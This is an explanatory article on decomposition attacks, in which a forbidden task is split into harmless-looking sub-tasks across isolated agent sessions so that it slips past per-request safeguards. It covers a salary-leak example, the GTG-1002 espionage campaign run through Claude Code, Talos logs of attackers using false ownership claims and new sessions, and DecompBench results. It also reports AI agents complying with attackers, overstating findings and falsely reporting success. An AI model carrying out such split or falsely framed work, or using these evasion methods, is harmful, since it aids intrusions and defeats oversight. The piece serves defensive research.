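# Split tasks in AI agent systems: how isolated contexts hide a forbidden operation, and how the whole can be checked

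## Why a check on each request can miss a forbidden whole

In AI safety, decomposition means splitting a forbidden operation into sub-tasks that each look acceptable on their own. An AI system that refuses the whole operation may still carry out all the sub-tasks, because its safeguards judge requests one at a time. This matters more now that AI systems can also read files, run code and send email, because each sub-task leaves a result that somebody can later combine with the others. Detecting the whole operation depends largely on what information a model or filter has when it decides.

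### The parts of an agent system

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and outputs either text or a tool call (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A tool call instructs a piece of software to do something, such as read a file, query a database or send a message. The software runs, its output is appended to the conversation, and the loop repeats.

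The context is everything the model is given when it produces its next output, including standing instructions, the conversation, opened files and tool results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it in tokens, the word fragments a model takes in. A fact about the user or task that is missing from the context plays no part in the model's decision. A session is one continuous run with one growing context. A new session starts without the old conversation, and earlier work enters the new context only if the agent opens a file or record left from it.

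An agent can also hand part of its job to a sub-agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The main agent sends it a message summarising the task, and the sub-agent works with its own tools and permissions, then returns a summary. This keeps the main agent's context small, which helps because models recall details less reliably as their context fills up. A sub-agent can read tens of thousands of tokens and often return only one or two thousand. The design isn't meant to hide anything, but a sub-agent that has only one part of a job has little basis for judging the rest.

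### Where the checks sit

A request can fail at three points. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. An input filter, a separate classifier, may block the request before the model answers. An output filter may block the answer before the requester receives it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced an input filter and an output-only filter with an "exchange classifier", which reads the model's answer as it appears, together with the conversation that led to it. This gives it more context than either of the old filters had. But a new session has no earlier conversation, so the classifier can read only one request and its answer.

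A request-level check is any refusal or filter that judges one request without considering earlier ones. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most language model services rely on such checks.

### The salary list

Suppose a firm gives its staff an office agent with access to the personnel database, a shared workspace and the mail system. One rule applies: salaries with names attached must not leave the firm. Ask the agent to mail a contractor a list of who earns what, and it refuses. So somebody opens three separate sessions and asks for three other things:

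1. Save a list of employees' names, by staff number, to the workspace.
2. Save a list of salaries, by staff number, to the workspace.
3. Mail the files in the workspace to the contractor.

The firm allows each of these requests for good reason. The name list is a staff directory, an analyst needs salaries without names for a budget, and contractors get files by mail every day. But this contractor now has two files that share a column, and can use a spreadsheet to match names to salaries in a minute.

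It helps to go through the contexts one by one. The session that saved the names contained no salaries and no outside address. The session that saved the salaries contained no names and, again, no address. The session that sent the mail contained a folder and an address, and an agent can attach files without opening them. Had it opened both, the two columns would have met in one context and a careful model might have balked, but nothing in the request called for that. The forbidden combination was never in any context at all. It came about in the workspace folder and then in the contractor's inbox. (Three employees who had never spoken to each other could have produced the same leak by accident.)

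Put formally, let $h$ be the forbidden goal, $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests and $C$ the check. A split task gets past the check when

$$C(h) = \text{refuse}, \qquad C(q_i) = \text{allow for every } i,$$

$$q_i \not\models h \text{ for every } i, \qquad \{q_1, \dots, q_k\} \models h,$$

where $\models$ reads "is enough to achieve". The second line is in substance the definition that Pramod and colleagues give; the first line adds the check. In the salary case $k$ is 3. Sun and colleagues add a sensible condition for a task to count: the sender must be unable to finish it without the service. Otherwise a refusal would have protected nothing in the first place.

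### Where the idea comes from

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that users can request permitted pieces in separate contexts and assemble a forbidden output from them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much a model's harmless answers leak. They had one model ask innocuous questions of a larger model behind input and output filters, then recorded how much the asking model's belief in the right answer to a forbidden question changed. If $p_0$ is the belief before the questions and $p_1$ is the belief after, the leakage is $p_1 \log(p_1/p_0)$. Multiplying by $p_1$ makes a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 count less than one from 0.1 to 0.9. Harmless questions leaked more than a common method of forcing the forbidden answer out directly in all four comparisons (three statistically significant), and they set off the filters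 less often.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split a forbidden job across more than one model. A capable model that refuses forbidden requests takes the hard but harmless part, and a weaker model that refuses little takes the easy but objectionable part. On one coding task, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Splitting the job but giving both parts to the same model did not produce this gain, so the gain came from combining different models. The capable model's provider would find only harmless requests in its own records, and the objectionable part may have run on someone else's machine.

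### Two things that resemble it

An escalating conversation also involves many requests, as a user moves step by step from harmless questions to a forbidden one. But those requests share a context, and the last one has to draw out an answer that is itself forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues point out that an output filter can therefore catch it. A split task never needs such an answer; the mail to the contractor, for example, is an ordinary mail.

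The other related problem is prompt injection, where a third party plants an instruction in a document, web page or email, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. For example, someone could hide a line in a supplier's invoice instructing the office agent to send out the payroll. The user is usually the victim, and a checker can at least compare the agent's actions with the user's request. That comparison doesn't help against a split task, because the user asked for every piece of it.

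### Why a stricter check is no remedy

Tightening the check would also block harmless requests, because $C$ takes a single request as its argument. To stop the salary leak, it has to refuse one of the three sub-tasks for everybody, including the analyst with the budget, whose request may be the same word for word. Sun and colleagues base their analysis on the point that no classifier of single requests, however good, can tell harmful users from harmless ones when both ask for the same things.

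Glukhov and colleagues proved a similar result. Suppose a defence limits the expected leakage of each answer to $\epsilon$. Because the questions can arrive in independent contexts, the defence cannot adjust to what it has already revealed, and the limit it can guarantee over $k$ questions is $k\epsilon$ plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. To keep the total low, the defence must reduce $\epsilon$ as $k$ grows. Their proposed mechanism does this by replacing some answers with blanks, and a harmless user who asks the same question gets blanks at the same rate.

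Real requests are seldom identical, and a sub-task might carry a faint trace of its purpose, such as an odd file name. But a check that can detect such traces could still raise mostly false flags. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests belong to split tasks, and that the check flags 90% of those 100 and 0.5% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. These numbers are invented, but 0.5% is also the largest share of unrelated requests that Sun and colleagues allow a service to block wrongly.

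In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests belongs to split tasks, and the check flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the proportion of right flags is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi$ at one in ten thousand, nearly everything hangs on $f$. Cunningham and colleagues supply two figures from practice. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and the new ones flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. If those rates stand in for $f$, and the 90% stays as it is, the example comes out like this:

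| Harmless requests flagged | Wrong flags per million requests | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the example) | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.38% (earlier classifiers) | about 3,800 | 90 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% (new classifiers) | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

The false positive rate that makes the third row look almost tolerable comes from classifiers built for a different problem. They look for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is often recognizable from the text of a single exchange. There is no reason to think a classifier could keep its false positive rate that low and still catch nine in ten of the staff directory requests that happen to serve a leak. If the requests in a split task are the same as everyone else's, the check flags them at the same 0.5% rate, which is an average of half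 a request in every 100.

A strict check still has an advantage, because stopping one necessary sub-task stops the whole. If a check caught each piece 90% of the time, all three pieces of the salary task would get through only once in a thousand attempts, assuming that its misses are independent and the sender gives up after a refusal. A provider might accept 5,000 wrong refusals per million to prevent a bad enough $h$, but would not do so for a salary list. Pramod and colleagues assume that whoever runs the system can stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so they ask how much a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate.

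Escalating flagged requests doesn't by itself let a request-level check catch a split task either. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a classifier that uses more compute, which makes the decision. In an earlier version, about 10% of traffic went on to that second stage. The first classifier can flag liberally because its flags are not refusals. This works when the second classifier can detect something in the exchange that the first one missed. In a split task, each request is harmless on its own, so the second classifier needs more than the same request, such as the other two sessions.

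### Three uses of context isolation

Context isolation means giving a session, sub-agent or tool its own context, with limited and defined channels to the others. It can hide a forbidden operation split across contexts, but defenders also use it, with quite different effects depending on where they put the boundaries.

When sub-tasks are isolated from each other, whoever judges each one can't see the whole task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) cleared the conversation history between sub-tasks, so that only changes in files and other systems connected them. Six of the seven agents they tested refused 88.3–96.4% of forbidden tasks when given the whole task at once, but only 5.5–16.6% when the tasks were split. Their main real-world example is the espionage campaign carried out through Claude Code, which Anthropic reported in November 2025.

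Limits on data and permissions can keep the pieces from coming together. The firm could remove the mail tool's access to payroll files, or bar any session that has touched them from sending mail outside. The names and salaries would still sit side by side in the workspace, but they would not reach the contractor, and no filter would have to guess anyone's intent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of work on this kind of protection. It sorts the work by the boundary at which isolation first fails: between the agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, or the outside environment. According to the survey, researchers in this area share a preference for boundaries that the system's structure enforces over boundaries that exist only as instructions in a prompt. Such boundaries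 may also block legitimate mail, such as salary figures without names that a contractor needs.

A monitor can also be isolated in its own context, where it can read the record of what the agents did without following the material that steered them, whether that was a user's plausible explanation or a line planted in a document. For this to work, the monitor must treat nothing in the record as an instruction. This isolation does not widen the monitor's "view", which is Pramod and colleagues' term for the part of the record that a monitor reads. A monitor whose view covers only the session with the mail has no more information than the agent had. It needs the other two sessions as well, so a person or program must first have worked out that the three belong together.

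## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation run through its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and authorities. It published the report in November.

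### What the people did and what the model did

The operators chose the targets and built a program that connected Claude Code to a set of mostly open-source security tools. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes on the results.

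Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at the peak arrived several times per second. No human types that fast, so a program must have sent them. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later. But it sees only what passes through Claude, and the request rate would not reflect, for example, the time the group spent building its framework.

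Claude also overstated its findings, reported credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Splitting the task may make the problem worse, because a session that starts from a false result has no earlier conversation that could reveal the mistake.

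### Who had the whole picture

The framework split the work into tasks, whereas a person did the splitting by hand in the salary example. Each Claude sub-agent received a technical task that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators presented the work as defensive testing. The framework's logic tracked the attack, determined when to move to the next phase and combined the results of many sessions.

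| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The aim, the targets, and the findings that came up for approval | Most of the detail of each step |
| Framework | The state of the attack and the results of all sessions | Authority to pass certain points without a person |
| Claude sub-agent | One technical task and a false account of its purpose | The real purpose and the other tasks |
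| Anthropic | The requests and answers that passed through Claude | At first, which accounts belonged to the operation; throughout, whatever the group did without Claude |

However, Anthropic states that the framework used Claude itself to break the attacks into tasks. If so, at least one Claude context contained a multi-stage attack, and splitting can't explain why that instance complied. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an external orchestrator. That matches Anthropic's account of the outer logic, but not its statement that Claude did the splitting.

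Claude also kept running notes in files on the services it had found, the credentials and the progress of the attack. The notes let the operators resume after a break or hand the work to a colleague. A session that opened them had much more in its context than one small task, but Anthropic doesn't specify which sessions did.

### How Anthropic found it

Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic itself says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It does not say what the trigger measured, which could have been the volume on one account, a run of flags from a classifier, or a link between accounts. Brown and colleagues' description fits the ten days after detection, when investigators worked out the extent of the operation and used Claude to analyse the data.

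Which of these came first matters in practice. An attack that runs for days at several requests per second may be noticed because of its volume, even if nobody has connected its parts. The three sessions of the salary leak would not stand out that way, so a monitor would have to link them first. Brown and colleagues' monitor tries to do this by searching across accounts.

Anthropic also didn't publish the date of the group's first request, so outsiders can't work out how long the operation ran before anyone noticed, though some intrusions succeeded in that time. In response to the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began to prototype early detection of autonomous attacks, which suggests it had no such system in full use that September.

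Even in hindsight, a list of the group's individual actions doesn't stand out much. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. The median was 16, and several actors with low risk scores used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the highest possible risk score, 100, which Guru, Moix and Klein attribute to how the group chained its techniques together through an agent. Anthropic assigned that score after investigating the group, so the score isn't evidence that a live check would have identified the group.

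### Splitting and the false role

The operators got Claude to cooperate by splitting the work and by falsely claiming to be employees of legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic's short announcement lists the two methods side by side. Its full report gives more weight to the lie, at least for the start of the campaign, and calls role-play "the key".

Splitting a task removes information from the context, while a false role adds information that makes a suspicious task look proper. A defender who joins the sessions recovers what splitting removed, but may still be deceived by the false role. An authorised penetration test (an attack that a company orders on its own systems to find weaknesses) leaves much the same joined record as a real attack, with scans, exploits and captured passwords. The test is legitimate because the owner consented to it, and somebody has to verify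 that consent outside the conversation.

Separating the effect of splitting the task from that of the false role would require testing the same task whole and split, each with and without the false role. Anthropic's report describes a single campaign in which the operators used both, so it can't provide this comparison.

Two details suggest that the false role was a large part of why Claude complied. First, Claude apparently split the tasks itself. Second, some of the tasks didn't look harmless on their own, the way a staff directory does. In Anthropic's database example, Claude logged in with harvested credentials, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A model would go along with those steps more readily if it believed the owner had agreed to them. But this is an inference from a summary, and the prompts that could settle it aren't public.

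### Doubts about the report

Security researchers first objected that Anthropic had published too little evidence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Kevin Beaumont complaining that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as server addresses) that let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruder. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said there was also nothing to support the attribution. Without such evidence, outsiders can't check who was behind the operation or how many intrusions succeeded. Others questioned Anthropic's motive. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture.

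The other dispute was about autonomy. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, researchers interviewed by several news outlets had found that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and automated attacks little better than decades-old tools. Even the House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which treats the case as a serious threat, calls the operation only "partially autonomous".

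Beaumont's remark that the attackers weren't inventing anything new fits Anthropic's own account, which says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and put its custom work into connecting them. An operation that uses old techniques can still need far fewer people. Whether this one did depends on Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign, which nobody outside the company has been able to check.

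Anthropic's later publications address part of the criticism, though not for this case. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for several other groups, but covers only operations the company disrupted from December 2025 on. It also claims that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of actor the company's investigators looked at. One of the groups, GTG-10007, used a lead agent to split reconnaissance and work inside compromised networks among many sub-agents running in parallel.

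Evidence from outside Anthropic has made general doubts about AI autonomy in cyberattacks harder to maintain. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, which the firm Dream reconstructed from about 1,400 of the attackers' files. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, each on its own target or technique, in twelve waves over roughly four days. They reportedly cracked 85 employee accounts. The intrusion came ten months after GTG-1002, a long time in this field, so it is weak evidence of what Claude could do in September 2025.

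Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why a model would do for these attackers what it refuses to do for everyone else, a question repeated in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Logs from other attackers suggest that the model often complies with their requests too.

### The Talos logs

The logs come from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco. Talos collected files that AI coding tools had left on attackers' machines, including records of prompts to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

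The attackers mostly claimed to have permission. Talos counts false claims to own the targeted equipment among the most common methods, and found that in many circumstances the models proceeded without further verification. It also saw many successful attempts to pass the work off as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Talos describes splitting risky work across sessions and files as another effective method. It gives no count or percentage for any of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* goes further than Talos by ranking splitting among the most common methods.

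In several of the cases, an unverified claim changed the model's response, and splitting played little or no part. One operator was building a system to send bulk mail to old address lists. The model objected that the plan came close to phishing, so it evidently had the relevant facts in its context, but it withdrew the objection after a single claim about who the recipients were.

Models pushed back in other cases, but inconsistently. In one set of 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation, while in other sessions a brief claim to own the site was enough. Axios reports that the study also found a habit of starting a new session in the middle of a task. A new session hides the earlier steps, but it also gives the sender another try at a model whose answers vary, and an observer may not be able to tell which was the reason.

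The timing of evidence was also a problem. One operator asked for a tool to test his home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model had already built a basic version when it emerged that he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It refused from then on, but he already had the tool. A monitor that adds up evidence over a session would have the same problem if the most revealing evidence arrived last.

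### Hephaestus

Talos' clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit for red teaming, which means attacking a system to test it. It ran several campaigns over months, from reconnaissance to lasting access, without a person acting in between. More than a dozen agents had separate roles, and none had the full objective. The 15 numbered playbooks each covered one stage.

That differs from GTG-1002, where Claude apparently divided up the work and so must have seen a larger plan. In Hephaestus, the operators had spread the plan over playbooks they wrote beforehand. A provider that searched its traffic for a single agent with the whole task would not find one, however well it read each context.

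The recovered files point to a series of successful compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had resisted. Talos names splitting as the core technique but also gives some credit to how the operators phrased the agents' instructions, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of splitting either. It adds that local models without safeguards have nothing to bypass, so the absence of refusals is evidence that a safeguard failed only if the agents ran on a model that had one.

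### From known cases to a rate

None of this material reveals how common split misuse is. If $N$ split operations take place, a provider detects a share $d$ of them and publishes a share $s$ of those it detects, then the number of published cases is

$$K = s\,d\,N.$$

The public knows $K$, but not what share of operations the provider catches or what share of those it publishes. Ten published cases could come from 40 operations, if the provider catches half and publishes half of those, or from 10,000, if it catches a tenth and publishes one in a hundred. Anthropic warns that its published cases aren't typical misuse, and Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk they found over the year. Talos' logs are biased differently because they come from people who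 left their files exposed. An operator who splits a task well and cleans up afterwards is likely to be missing from both collections.

It is just as hard to tell how much the safeguards stopped. Most of GTG-1002's roughly thirty targets escaped, possibly because Anthropic banned the accounts in time, because the targets' own defences held, or because Claude reported a way in that didn't exist. Anthropic doesn't break the failures down by cause. Even a clear refusal may not end an attack. When a model refused one of the operators in the Talos logs, he switched to a model without safeguards and carried on.

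## DecompBench: how often agents refuse a task once it is split

Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench to measure how much splitting a task matters. They gave seven agents 253 forbidden tasks, first whole and then in pieces. Real attacks don't allow this comparison, because nobody sees the same attackers ask for the whole task at once. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, social engineering and the destruction of systems. Audit tampering (24.5%) and financial crime (22.1%) make up almost half.

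### Building the tasks

The researchers began with a catalogue of 335 single actions that the software in their test environment allows, such as querying a database or posting a message, none of which is harmful in itself. They wrote 101 attack templates by hand. Each template is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which an arrow between two steps means that one needs the other's output, and no path loops back. A program filled the steps with actions from the catalogue, often in several ways per template. One language model rejected implausible combinations, another wrote up the rest as instructions, and the researchers checked the results. Tasks involve 2.6 services on average, and about one in nine also requires the agent to write to a simulated colleague.

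Every task should meet four criteria:

1. The whole task is harmful as stated.
2. It takes several dependent steps, so no single action completes it.
3. Each sub-task is harmless alone, and together they achieve the whole.
4. A weak model without safeguards can't complete the whole task.

The salary list meets the first three conditions but might fail the fourth. Quite a small model may be able to run two database queries and send an email, and somebody who has a small model that never refuses doesn't need to trick a more capable one.

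### Why older tasks mislead

Splitting tasks from existing benchmarks would have been less work, but agents already carry out many of those tasks whole, so an attacker has no reason to split them. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark MT-AgentRisk by spreading 365 harmful tasks, mostly from older collections, over several turns of a conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received those tasks whole, it refused only 43.6% and completed 44.7%. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), one of the collections they used, reports unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of its safety-vulnerable tasks, depending on the model.

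Some older tasks also don't split cleanly, so one piece still reveals the purpose. In MT-AgentRisk, only 30.4% of the conversions break the task into parts. The rest leave the harmful task intact and reach it indirectly. Older tasks can also be too easy. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025), web searches and open models without safeguards are generally enough to complete most tasks in existing misuse benchmarks.

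Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk as well. The table gives the share of tasks each agent refused, whole and then split:

| Agent | MT-AgentRisk | DecompBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% → 24.4% | 88.3% → 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% → 19.5% | 90.4% → 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% → 7.4% | 23.8% → 1.8% |

Splitting lowers GPT-5-mini's refusal rate by 22 percentage points on the older tasks and by 83 on DecompBench. The larger figure has its own bias, because DecompBench's unsplit tasks state the harmful objective outright. A real attacker might be less open about the objective even without splitting the task, and would then meet fewer refusals to begin with.

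### What carries over between sub-tasks

In the split version, the agent receives an average of six sub-tasks, one at a time. DecompBench clears the conversation after each one to simulate an attacker who uses a different account for every sub-task. Only the changed files, database rows and messages carry over, as in the salary example.

So an agent can't use anything in the first four requests as a reason to refuse the fifth. It might open a file left by an earlier session, but an ordinary file doesn't record why it was made. A system could attach labels that travel with the data, but DecompBench doesn't try this. We should therefore expect a low refusal rate, but the benchmark also shows how far the rate drops and whether agents can still finish the job without remembering the earlier sub-tasks.

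### Refusals and completed tasks

Each task has about four conditions that a successful attack must produce, such as a particular row in a database. The agent completes the task only if it meets all of them. For split tasks, refusing any sub-task counts as a refusal.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
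| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

For the six agents that refused most tasks when given them whole, splitting the tasks raised the full completion rate from at most 2.8% to 42.7–68.3%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, seldom refused whole tasks, so splitting had few refusals to remove, but its completion rate still doubled.

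That doubling suggests that splitting also makes the work easier, since someone else has already done the planning. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse and about 33% of the split tasks it didn't refuse. In each run, GPT-5-mini completed none of the roughly 30 whole tasks it didn't refuse. This comparison is rough, because the tasks an agent refuses may differ from those it doesn't. Still, the rise in completion probably overstates the effect of fewer refusals alone, and the refusal rate is the cleaner measure.

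The refusal rate for split tasks also looks higher than the rate for single requests, because each task gives the agent about six chances to object. If an agent refuses each sub-task with probability $r$, independently of the others, it refuses at least one of $k$ with probability

$$R = 1 - (1 - r)^k.$$

With $k = 6$, the lowest and highest rates in the table, 1.8% and 16.6%, correspond to an $r$ of about 0.3% and 3%.

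### Were the sub-tasks really harmless?

To check the third criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues gave each of the 1,522 sub-tasks, without the whole task or the neighbouring sub-tasks, to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the sub-tasks harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. On a sample of 150 sub-tasks, one human annotator agreed with Llama Guard 4 on 142, with Qwen3Guard on 148 and with Granite Guardian on 146.

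The guards flagged the remaining 3% of sub-tasks, or about 46. If each belonged to a different task, 18% of the split tasks would contain a flagged piece. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused nearly that share. They may have refused because some pieces still looked suspicious, without inferring any larger plan, although the totals don't show whether agents and guards objected to the same pieces. Blocking everything the guards flag wouldn't help much. If they flagged ordinary office requests at the same 3% rate, they would wrongly block six times as many as Sun and colleagues allow.

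### Most failures came from lack of skill

Refusals account for 2.8–32.1% of the split tasks that agents failed to complete, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried and got something wrong. Faulty commands to a service were the most common error for four of the seven agents.

Some of these errors come from the isolation itself. In one task, the agent had to message three employees in turn to get information that each next step needed. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, which every later step then used. The agent reported success throughout. A human attacker who checked the results between steps, as GTG-1002's operators had to, might have caught the mistake, so the completion rates may understate how often a supervised attack would succeed.

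Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues read the logs and blamed "overthinking". More frequent refusals can explain up to about a third of the gap between the two Claude models and about half of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5-mini. The benchmark counts only explicit refusals, so an agent that stalled out of caution would be recorded as incompetent. Caution could therefore explain some of the newest models' apparent lack of skill.

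### The weak model that never refuses

The fourth criterion needs a control, because the benchmark would mean little if any model without safeguards could do the whole tasks. The researchers used an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model altered to remove its refusals. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks but completed none. It met 5.9% of the conditions, fewer than any other agent, including those that refused nearly everything.

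This rules out the easiest way round the safeguards, but a determined attacker would choose a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024. GLM-5.3, whose weights are also public, is far more capable, and it completed seven of the roughly 26 whole tasks it didn't refuse. A version without refusals might complete many more, and an attacker using it wouldn't need to split tasks. The control would be more convincing with a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

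### How firm the figures are

Kothamasu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B three times each and the other four agents once. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate on whole tasks had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across its runs, so small differences between the frontier models mean little, but a drop of nearly 80 points is too large to be explained by this variation.

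The services were test copies of real programs, such as the code host GitLab and the database PostgreSQL, filled with invented data. In a company's own installation, restricted permissions or watchful colleagues might hinder the task, and DecompBench's results don't account for either.

Fixed rules checked about three quarters of the conditions. GPT-4o, which had also written and split the tasks, judged the rest wholly or in part. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.3% of a sample of 150 judged conditions. Each task has about one such condition on average, so even if every disagreement were a mistake in the agents' favour, the completion rates would fall by only about nine points.

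A refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent did nothing. When given whole tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine, yet it still met 13.7% of all conditions, far more than nine tasks would normally contain. Either it did part of the work before refusing, or some conditions hold without any harmful act.

### Does refusal depend on seeing the whole?

Agents in DecompBench probably refused split tasks less often because they couldn't see the whole task. But splitting also changed the wording and difficulty, which may have affected refusals too. DecompBench doesn't include the test that would separate these effects, which is to run the same sub-tasks in the same order in a conversation that the researchers don't clear.

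*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a visible history affects refusals, using cybersecurity questions put to eight chat models. The models gave full help in 74.2% of cases when asked directly, and in 57.2% after a prewritten dialogue that kept the original request in view and approached it in stages. Of the 105 answers that changed from full help to refusal, 57 referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed helpful. A visible history can therefore make models more careful. However, full help with plainly legitimate questions also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200, and two of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, became more helpful after the dialogue. The study tested only chat answers, so the models had no files to change or email to send.

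Keeping the history visible helped less with agents. Li and colleagues kept the conversation in place in their tests, yet completion still rose by an average of 16 percentage points when they spread a task over several turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, presents STING, a test that also keeps the conversation. Across its 176 scenarios (44 behaviours in four versions each), all five agents did more of the harmful work than when given a single prompt.

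An agent can evidently have all the parts of a split task in its context and still not recognize what they do together. A separate checker may do better with the same record. Li and colleagues had one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the full course of each task while another did the work. On 100 tasks, the completion rate fell from 88% to 16%.

DecompBench tests no defence of this kind. DecomposedHarm, another collection of split tasks, tests monitors that read a whole session. In DecompBench, each sub-task is its own session, so someone would have to link the six sessions before such a monitor could read them together.

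## Orchestrators and sub-agents: who sees the whole task

DecompBench's agents received tasks that had already been split. An orchestrator holds the full task, splits it, and gives the parts to sub-agents, so a user can type a forbidden request in one message and leave the splitting to the system. At least one model then has the whole request in its context, where a check can examine it.

### Why sub-agents start with an empty context

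Short contexts help models recall details and also save computation and memory. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to keep contexts short: trimming the history, moving parts of it into files, and giving side tasks to sub-agents with clean contexts. Short contexts also limit interference from side tasks, which can fill the main conversation with material the agent won't need again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* treats such material as noise.

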